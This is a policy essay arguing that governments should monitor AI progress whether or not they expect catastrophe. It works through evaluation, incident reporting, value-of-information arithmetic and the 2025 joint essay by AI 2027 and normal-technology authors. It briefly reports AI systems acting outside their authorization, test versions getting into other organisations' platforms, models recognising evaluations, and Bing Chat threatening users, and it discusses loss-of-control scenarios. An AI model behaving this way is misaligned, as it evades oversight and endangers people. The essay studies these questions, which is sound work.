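# The case for monitoring AI progress without assuming extreme risk

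## What is monitored, and who disagrees about AI

Monitoring AI progress means tracking, over months and years, what AI systems can do, how companies develop them, who uses them and what goes wrong. Companies, governments, universities and small independent groups all do some of it. Plenty of people support monitoring without expecting AI to cause human extinction. Some of them think extinction is impossible, while others think it is unlikely or less pressing than harms already under way. Many other supporters do fear extinction, so an onlooker can easily assume that monitoring stems only from that fear.

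The monitored systems are mostly general-purpose. A *model* is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A chatbot is a model plus an interface, filters and other software. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it more widely, to include specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on top of them. Under either definition, a frontier model in January may no longer be one by December.

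An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists examples such as creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. Because an agent's mistakes are actions, monitoring only its written answers would miss some of what matters.

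An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run. Users can modify the model as they please, and its developer cannot see what they do with it on their own machines or take it back.

### Measurement, monitoring, oversight, restriction

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments build their own capacity to track AI. Jess Whittlestone then worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. The paper defines *measurement* as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and *monitoring* as measurement repeated over time to detect changes.

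Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition as one of their examples. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems for the Gender Shades project and found that performance varied with people's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred systems and again found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark call both of these periodic audits, and would like governments to produce such results continuously instead, because companies keep changing their systems. A product that passed last year's test may have been trained on new data since then, and might not pass now.

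Inflation statistics illustrate the difference between measurement, monitoring, oversight and restriction. Pricing a basket of goods once is measurement, and pricing the same basket every month is monitoring. Neither gives the statistician any power over shopkeepers. *Oversight* is monitoring by someone who can also demand answers or changes, such as a parliament that can summon the governor of the central bank to explain the figures. A price freeze is a *restriction*, and its counterparts in AI are licences, bans and pauses. Monitoring and restriction can each happen without the other.

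In AI, too, measuring a risk and acting on it are separate steps. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for their potential for biological misuse, describes a recent case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave the group access to a new model on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. An early variant that lacked one layer of safeguards rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests, though the variants with full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The decision to change the model was OpenAI's, and if the company had not acted, SecureBio could have done little more than publish its finding, because it has no legal powers.

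Not everyone distinguishes these terms so sharply. Bengio and colleagues define "post-deployment monitoring" to include fixing the problems that turn up. People also often confuse how much a monitor can see with what it can demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside assessors check companies' practices and safety claims with deep access to non-public information. An assessor might have that access and still be unable to compel anything. Whittlestone and Clark asked for much less access. They generally wanted governments to look only at what an ordinary customer could see, and they expressly ruled out privileged access to companies' intellectual property.

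### What there is to watch

A model's development starts with its inputs, which are computing power, data, money and skilled people. Whittlestone and Clark note that changes in these inputs can sometimes give warning before any test of a finished system does. For example, computer-vision companies went from training on millions of images to training on billions, and an observer could have noticed that shift without testing a product.

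Capabilities are what a system can do, and how well. Researchers usually measure them with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI systems. *Evaluation* is a broader term for any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including SecureBio's. Benchmarks suit monitoring because anyone can run the same tasks on the next model and compare the results. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to score is also precise enough to optimise for, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains. They can also be too low if an agent stumbles over a feature of the test unrelated to the skill being measured.

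The 2021 proposal covered open research and products on the market, but barely covered development inside companies. That is harder to leave out now. Two opposed groups of forecasters point out in a joint 2025 essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to have AI systems take over the work of developing AI, or *AI R&D automation*. A company can use a model for its own research before releasing it, and monitoring that starts at release would miss that period.

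Use and effects need to be monitored separately from capabilities, because a system can do well in testing and badly in practice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on a diagnosis that had already been made.

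The last category is *incidents*, events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorization. Statisticians cannot sample incidents on a schedule, as they do prices. Incidents come to light when somebody notices them and is willing to report them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported security incidents in which test versions of their technology got into other organisations' online platforms.

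### Extreme risk, and ways of rejecting it

An *extreme risk scenario* is one in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also include a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month would be a disaster but not extreme in this sense, and people who dismiss extreme scenarios may still worry a great deal about such an attack.

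People dismiss extreme AI scenarios for different reasons. Some think the scenarios are impossible, perhaps because they find the idea of a machine intelligence far beyond all human ability confused. It is also common to think they are possible but improbable, or that they are a remote problem for people several decades from now, who will understand it better. Others call the subject a distraction. They may grant that AI might one day kill everyone, but object that the topic takes attention away from the people AI systems are hurting today.

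It matters which of these views someone holds, because evidence affects each differently. No benchmark result will make a confused idea coherent. But a judgement that something is improbable or remote depends partly on how fast the technology is advancing, which people can measure and can be wrong about. Priorities depend on how much harm is happening now as well as on forecasts.

Real people also mix these attitudes. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, which sounds as if they think it is impossible. Yet they present their picture of the future as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also acknowledge, in a passage quoted in the joint essay, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do come to improve themselves.

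### Four groups

Expert opinion does not settle who is right. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, who differed on how quickly capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become. They consider a range of scenarios plausible for 2030, from a plateau near current capabilities to dramatic acceleration. Four groups recur in arguments about what to do in the meantime.

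Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Once AI systems automate AI research, they expect an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability. In the joint essay later that year, three of them gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

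The *normal-technology authors* are Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay AI as Normal Technology appeared in the same month. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the gains from electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. In their newsletter of the same name, they reject the label of AI sceptics and argue that both benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed.

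*Critics who put present harms first* focus on what AI systems already do to people, such as misidentifying them, discriminating against them or putting their faces into fake videos. Gender Shades is a good example of the evidence they value because it measures how named products fail an identifiable group of people. Many of these critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from the people already being harmed.

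*Advocates of light regulation* worry more about the burden of rules than about most of the harms rules might prevent. They expect heavy requirements to delay useful products and favour companies large enough to afford the paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want high-stakes uses regulated, also find it credible that existing rules for high-risk AI could produce "runaway bureaucracy".

### The state of AI in early December 2026

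By early December 2026 the leading companies were releasing new frontier models within days of one another. Between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google added three models to its Gemini 4 series and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them was open-weight. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmarks, at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals one setting lower, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to the Polish site Geekweek in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, in part because the model did not stay within its authorization as well as the company wanted. It also paused training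 of its most capable systems and, Bloomberg reported, resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. In its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed the model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to outside users at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the same document, OpenAI reported more signs than in GPT-6 Astra that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated.

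## Why information about AI is worth having even if catastrophe is unlikely

Even a government that expects AI to turn out much like electricity must make decisions about it, such as whether hospitals may buy a diagnostic tool or how much to spend on defences against automated cyberattacks. Companies know more about their systems than governments do, and the systems change faster than governments can change the law. Monitoring could give governments some of the information they lack. They should therefore monitor AI wherever the mistakes this prevents would be worse than the expense, whether or not AI poses a risk of extinction.

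Companies know more partly because they choose which of their findings to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it, although other researchers could have learned from one. Companies also have reasons not to write such things down. The paper quotes legal advice from 2016 warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. As a result, a government that asks for documents after an accident may find that none were written.

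The mismatch in speed is called the *pacing problem*. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) illustrate it with a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Official forecasts can lag too. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew at roughly 25% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, which would give legislators more time, but legislators would still need to know how far it had spread.

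### The 2021 proposal and its predictions

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build a permanent capacity to track AI. They pointed out that the field already produces many benchmark scores, papers and datasets, which governments could collect but mostly did not. Officials tended to convene experts when an issue arose, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard. They wanted government to set the questions and keep the core data, even if universities or contractors did some of the work. This would also leave the public sector with staff who understood the technology.

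Most of the uses Whittlestone and Clark had in mind were mundane. Officials could rank products by fairness or energy use, as the Energy Star programme does for appliances. If AI for cyberattack was advancing faster than AI for cyberdefence, a government could spend more on cyberdefence. Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a decision an official had to make. They worried that a government might otherwise set up a measurement body whose results never reached the people who needed them.

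They also predicted what would happen "over the coming years" if governments ignored the proposal. Governments then adopted about half of it, so the predictions are hard to judge. Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025. Canada, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US had all set up institutes to study AI. Only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents, and only the EU required developers to report on how people used their systems after release.

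One prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release systems that harmed third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Third parties have since been harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI, and adds that systematic data on how common and severe these are remain limited. But the people committing the fraud are mostly users of the systems, not the companies that built them. This evidence doesn't show companies' motives, so it can't establish whether they released anything because nobody was counting the harm.

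Whittlestone and Clark also expected the gap in knowledge to widen, new releases to surprise policymakers, and hurried, ill-informed laws to follow. The gap did widen. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of most leading systems made their code, models and methods broadly available before 2020 but have since become more selective. This weakened Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, which relied on published research and on products that anyone could buy.

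Whittlestone and Clark's point about hurried laws has held up less well. The EU had already proposed its AI Act when they were writing, and did not pass it until March 2024. Canada's AI and Data Act, introduced in 2022, failed in committee. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, arguing that rules must rest on empirical evidence. In January 2025, President Trump overturned President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Some of this lawmaking may have been ill-informed, but delay and reversal look at least as common as haste. Some of the surprises came before release, as when test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology got into other organisations' platforms.

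Their remaining prediction was that private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that suited them commercially. Companies did fill much of it. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most risk management is still voluntary. In these frameworks, the companies decide what to measure and which results call for action. It is harder to show that the measurements serve narrow commercial ends. OpenAI's own findings about GPT-6.1 Astra helped to stop its release, which must have hurt sales.

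Whittlestone and Clark were better at forecasting what governments would fail to know than what legislatures would do about it. Their forecasts would have been easier to judge with dates and numbers. They predicted only that "some version" of these events would occur, which is hard to get wrong.

### Which uncertainties can looking resolve?

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The asteroid's course already determined whether it would hit, so the 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements. Further measurements resolved the question. This is *epistemic* uncertainty. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to turn that figure into 0% or 100%, because so much depends on events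 that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *stochastic* uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if nobody yet knows whether it is zero, but research might settle the matter. The most speculative AI risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system does enormous damage by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. The standard example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that literal-minded would fail much simpler tests first. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. But they accept that this argument depends on assumptions about how people build and deploy AI, and that research can help test those assumptions. Someone who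 thinks the risk is zero should therefore welcome research into it.

The comparison with an asteroid is imperfect. AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas YR4 remained the same rock from one observation to the next. A reassuring result about one model is therefore weaker evidence about its successor, which is a reason to repeat the measurement. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which an asteroid cannot do. Much of what AI will do to a society depends on choices that people have yet to make, so part of the uncertainty is of the same kind as the uncertainty about nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that data will ever reconcile the rival worldviews, and hope only to reduce the uncertainty.

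They would like officials to consider how every AI policy affects the supply of evidence, whatever else the policy is for. That effect can be a reason for or against a policy. For example, open-weight models allow more researchers to study the risks, but it may be easier to see how people use a model when the company keeps its weights private.

Since the disagreement will persist, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to seek *robust* policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. If a legislature makes companies report serious AI failures because of a baseless fear that machines will take over, hospitals will still learn which tools are failing. If the legislature instead mistakes AI for ordinary software, the same reports may contain the first signs of trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor count such reporting, whistleblower protections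 and early warning systems among the policies that would help whatever the future of AI. Requiring a licence to build powerful models might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is normal technology, they expect it to concentrate the market and make other risks worse.

However, passing this test is only a weak reason to make a measurement. Counting AI press releases every month would do no harm, but it would waste a ministry's time. To tell which measurements are worth funding, we need some idea of what information is worth.

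### Putting a price on a test

The *value of information* is the expected loss from the best choice available now, minus the expected loss if the information arrives before the choice. Expected loss is the average loss over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

A hypothetical health ministry is deciding whether to spend 10 million, in its local currency, on stronger defences for its hospitals' computers. An AI model due for release soon may or may not be able to help criminals break in. If it can, attacks will cost 200 million without the defences and 40 million with them. If it cannot, there will be no attacks.

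Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of doing nothing is 200*p*, and the expected cost of buying the defences is 10 + 40*p*. These are equal when *p* is 6.25%, so the ministry should buy the defences only if it thinks the danger is more likely than that.

A perfect test would always reveal whether the model is dangerous. The ministry would then buy defences only when it needed them, and its expected cost would fall to 50*p*. If *p* is below 6.25%, the test is therefore worth 200*p* − 50*p*, or 150*p*. If *p* is above 6.25%, it is worth 10 + 40*p* − 50*p*, or 10(1 − *p*).

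| Probability of danger | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | Buy defences | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 90% | Buy defences | 46 | 45 | 1 |

A sceptic who puts the danger at 2% should pay up to 3 for the test, because the sceptic plans to do nothing and the test might prevent a very expensive mistake. A pessimist at 90% should pay no more than 1. The pessimist will buy the defences anyway, so the test can only save an unnecessary purchase in the one case in ten where the model is harmless. The test is worth most, about 9.4, to someone who puts the danger at 6.25% and can't decide whether to buy the defences.

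Anyone who puts the probability of the danger between about 0.7% and 90% should pay more for the test than the pessimist would. This argument doesn't apply to people who think the danger is impossible, since they should pay nothing. But the danger here is an attack on hospitals, which many people who find machine takeover absurd would not find absurd.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and this test raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch 16 of the 20 dangerous ones, miss 4 and raise 98 false alarms. A ministry that bought defences after every alarm would pay 50 for each dangerous model caught, 200 for each one missed and 10 for each false alarm. The total would be 2,580, or about 2.6 per model, compared with 4 for doing nothing, so the test is worth about 1.4 per model.

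If the false-alarm rate is 40%, the ministry makes 392 unnecessary purchases and its average cost rises to about 5.5, which is more than the cost of doing nothing. The probability of danger after an alarm is just under 4%, still too low to justify the defences. A sensible ministry would therefore ignore the alarm, which makes the test worthless. With these costs, the test stops being worthwhile when the false-alarm rate reaches about 24%.

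Even the better test is no use to the pessimist, who started out 90% sure of danger. If the test detects nothing, the pessimist should still think there is a two-thirds chance of danger, and should still buy the defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to making AI policy by this kind of arithmetic. Motor insurers can use records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI risk can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is strongest for extinction, where people also disagree about how to value the outcome. It matters less here, because the ministry doesn't need an exact probability. The perfect test is worth at least 1 to anyone whose estimate lies between 0.7% and 90%, so such wide disagreement among forecasters looks like a reason to buy it. But the costs in the example are also guesses, and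 a ministry that guesses badly could easily pay for the wrong test.

### When monitoring is not worth it

The argument fails if no result would change a decision. This could happen because the minister has promised never to spend the money, or because the defences take two years to install and the result arrives only two weeks before the model. Winter and Bullock stress that governments need years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and design legal powers, so a warning could easily come too late to use. One safeguard is to decide the response in advance. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies adopt "if-then" rules, under which particular findings automatically trigger tighter controls. The paper does not test whether such rules work.

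The argument also fails if the signal is too noisy, as with the 40% false-alarm rate. Physicians had this kind of problem when Epic's sepsis tool overwhelmed them with false alerts.

The case for monitoring fails if monitoring costs more than it saves. At a 2% probability, the ministry should refuse to pay 2 for a test worth 1.4. It should also count the time of the companies' staff, any delay to useful products and the risk that sensitive details leak. Supporters of monitoring can be rather casual about these downsides. Casper and colleagues discuss a rule that would make developers register expensive models with the government. They say some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, but call this practically negligible next to the large-scale risks of AI. The cost of the paperwork should instead be compared with the harm it would prevent, which may be a small fraction of all the harm AI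 could do.

The ministry's calculation leaves out a benefit of monitoring. Once somebody has paid for a test and published the result, insurers, schools and other countries' hospitals can use it too. A test might be worth having even if it is too expensive for any one of them, which is a good reason for governments to pay for information that no single buyer would commission.

### The evidence dilemma

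Policymakers often have to decide before good information exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Governments facing this dilemma have some influence over how quickly evidence arrives. According to the same report, the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well companies' current practices reduce risks. The report also describes steps that China, the EU and the US have begun to take to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. So a government that is unsure whether to restrict a system can require information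 about it in the meantime.

This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. People keep using the system while the information comes in, and a good record so far may be weak evidence that the system is safe. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

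### How much evidence should a rule need?

The debate over "evidence-based AI policy" is about what governments may do before the evidence is in. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that they should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In an article on science- and evidence-based AI policy published the same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" measures, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard.

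Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that such standards can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They consider the existing evidence skewed, because companies disclose selectively and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For instance, it is fairly easy to train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a demographic group, but much harder to detect the subtler associations that remain. The industry also does much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. If only well-documented risks justify action, risks that are inconvenient to study will be left out.

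Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long called for more research to delay regulation. They print three statements with the topics removed and invite readers to guess where each came from. The statements, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation. But people can also ask for better evidence in good faith, and similar wording can't show who is doing so. A call for more research should be judged by how much evidence already exists.

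Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process regulation* governs how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay a ban, but it is no reason to leave off the label. Casper and colleagues list 15 process regulation goals for AI, such as registering models, assessing their risks, documenting security measures and reporting incidents. They argue that companies would have a reason to manage risks properly if courts and the public could see the resulting documents.

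One worry is that information collected now will later be used to justify heavier rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the information persuades policymakers that the rules are needed, and they don't think a democracy should be protected from its own access to information. This is a good reply to the worry that accurate data will lead to heavier rules, but it is less reassuring if the worry is that legislators will misread the data, perhaps by assuming that a rise in reported incidents means more incidents are happening.

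In July 2025 *Science* published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a new article by Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan. According to its subtitle, policy should be informed by scientific evidence and should also help to generate it. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) suggest that when experts disagree about a category of risks, policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster. This is very close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for when they criticised the 2024 article, whose proposals for further research they found so vague that existing work arguably satisfied some of them already. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues had quoted as part of the evidence-based camp, now also recommend "evidence-seeking policies".

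The remaining dispute is mostly about restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a restriction, though not always a decisive one. Nobody in the debate has said how much evidence would be enough, and there is no agreed way to decide. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that public health has a formal system for grading evidence, whereas AI policy has no established process for forming a scientific consensus. He also observes that NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there is very little evidence about what people use general-purpose models for. More papers may not help much if AI companies don't share the relevant data.

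### Paying to keep options open

Winter and Bullock draw a more ambitious conclusion from the same uncertainty. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently later, if it becomes clear that they must. Their recommendations include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing before release and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

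Part of the case for monitoring AI is aimed at people who dislike regulation. If AI becomes important enough to national security, governments will eventually regulate it, and a government that hasn't prepared is likely to do so clumsily and too harshly. People who oppose bad rules therefore have reason to want a government that knows what it is doing. Proponents of monitoring also criticize the strictest precautionary principle, which would forbid any risky activity until someone proves it safe, because it ignores the harm that regulation can do.

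However, they go too far in saying that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on this. They reason that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, so a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worth many times its cost. For information, at least, this doesn't follow. Suppose the loss from an attack on undefended hospitals were 200,000 instead of 200, with everything else in the example unchanged. At a 2% probability, the ministry should then buy the defences even without a test, and a perfect test would be worth 9.8. That is only about three times its value in the original example, although the potential loss is a thousand times larger. The test can never be worth more than 10, because the ministry can always buy the defences for 10 without testing. When the danger is enormous and the remedy is cheap, it makes sense to pay for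 the remedy. Information is worth a very large sum only when the remedy is also very expensive, as a halt to AI development would be.

Much of the spending Winter and Bullock propose is for the ability to act, including expert staff and flexible legal powers, which is more like the defences than the test. But their case for it also assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years. Someone who expects the transformation to take several decades can support the reporting requirements and the testing but reject the spending.

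## What optimists and pessimists agree on, and where agreement ends

On 12 November 2025 Asterisk published a joint essay by people who expect very different futures for AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write AI 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor represented the normal-technology view. The sixth author, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini, had brought the group together. In several of the essay's eleven points they call for closer monitoring of AI companies, so the essay is a good test of whether people want the same monitoring for different reasons.

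The essay began at a workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days looking for near-term questions on which people strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations at CSET and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

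The first five points are mostly forecasts. For example, none of the six authors would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. This agreement may not last. The AI 2027 authors accept "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if it did arrive within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. Agreement on the policy points is supposed to last longer, because the six think many of these actions would be sensible in any possible future.

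### The same measures for different reasons

The eighth point covers transparency and auditing. The authors think developers should have to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent audits of frontier systems both during training and at the end of it, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and "safe harbors" for outside researchers who test the systems.

The essay barely covers why each side wants these things, but Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, helps explain it. They argue there that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would contribute to "AI psychosis", while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen. Institutions therefore have to react to harms that nobody planned for, and can do so sooner if companies tell them what is going wrong.

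All six authors agree that nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI to behave as people want, and that evaluations often miss the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage the problem anyway. *AI 2027* puts more weight on the risk of losing control of the systems and predicts that those other controls will fail as systems become superhuman. On this view, a fault that auditors miss during training could be impossible to correct later.

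The ninth point is that governments should build the expertise to track AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say the government should use this expertise to run early warning systems and quickly pass information to the people who must defend themselves, such as those who run schools, hospitals and power grids. The other side is more interested in a few powerful users, which statistics on the average hospital would miss. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team names AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most.

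The two sides also read existing figures differently. According to one study, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low hours as a reason to doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Better statistics might not settle this disagreement, though both sides would use them. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people in the debate can't agree even about things they could observe now, and would like more of the effort put into prediction to go toward measuring the present.

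The eleventh point all six authors agree on is that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. They want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, safety incidents and evaluation results. The AI 2027 team expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years, inside the AI companies. These companies have little regulation and can use their own latest models immediately, so outsiders might notice nothing until a company released something.

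Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles in the outside world, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold back self-improving AI. They accept that successful self-improvement would count against their thesis, so they could use information from inside AI companies to decide whether to change their minds. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through benchmarks, into an early warning system for agents capable enough to have transformative effects.

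The essay leaves out licences and pauses, as well as who would pay the auditors and what should happen to a system that fails an audit. Its six signatories would find it harder to agree on those questions.

 The authors could put their names to the list partly because it leaves those answers open.

### Support from other directions

Two of CSET's own researchers had tried a similar reconciliation a year earlier, between people who fear extinction from AI and people who work on the harms it does now. Each group tended to dismiss the other's worries, but in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that both would gain from expert regulators, better measurement, outside audits and a public system for tracking incidents. For instance, people working on present harms could use incident records to see where to act, and those who fear extinction could use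 them to learn how more powerful systems might fail.

Arnold and Toner report that both groups had already called for outside audits. They argue mainly that incident tracking and disclosure could appeal to both, which is weaker evidence of what critics of present harms want. Some politicians on the left have since asked for oversight in their own terms. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, said on 13 September 2026 that the public must oversee AI so that it doesn't serve a few people at everyone else's expense, according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026).

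Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, made a national security argument in a New York Times op-ed on 4 May 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) reproduces its opening. They warned that the United States was competing with authoritarian powers over AI and had no strong plan for its dangers. They wanted Congress to mandate audits of developers' "safety claims and processes". The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* quotes that passage to attack it.

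Ten days later, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a conservative case that markets need rules in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Thayer cites warnings about human extinction, but much of his argument concerns children who form romantic attachments to chatbots and large companies that can sway public opinion. He asks for clear rules on transparency and accountability without "heavy-handed regulation".

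Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, came closest to making a case that both optimists and pessimists could accept. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she wrote that whether people want AI to move fast or slowly, nobody can measure how fast it is moving now. The public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and the developers have billions in investment to justify.

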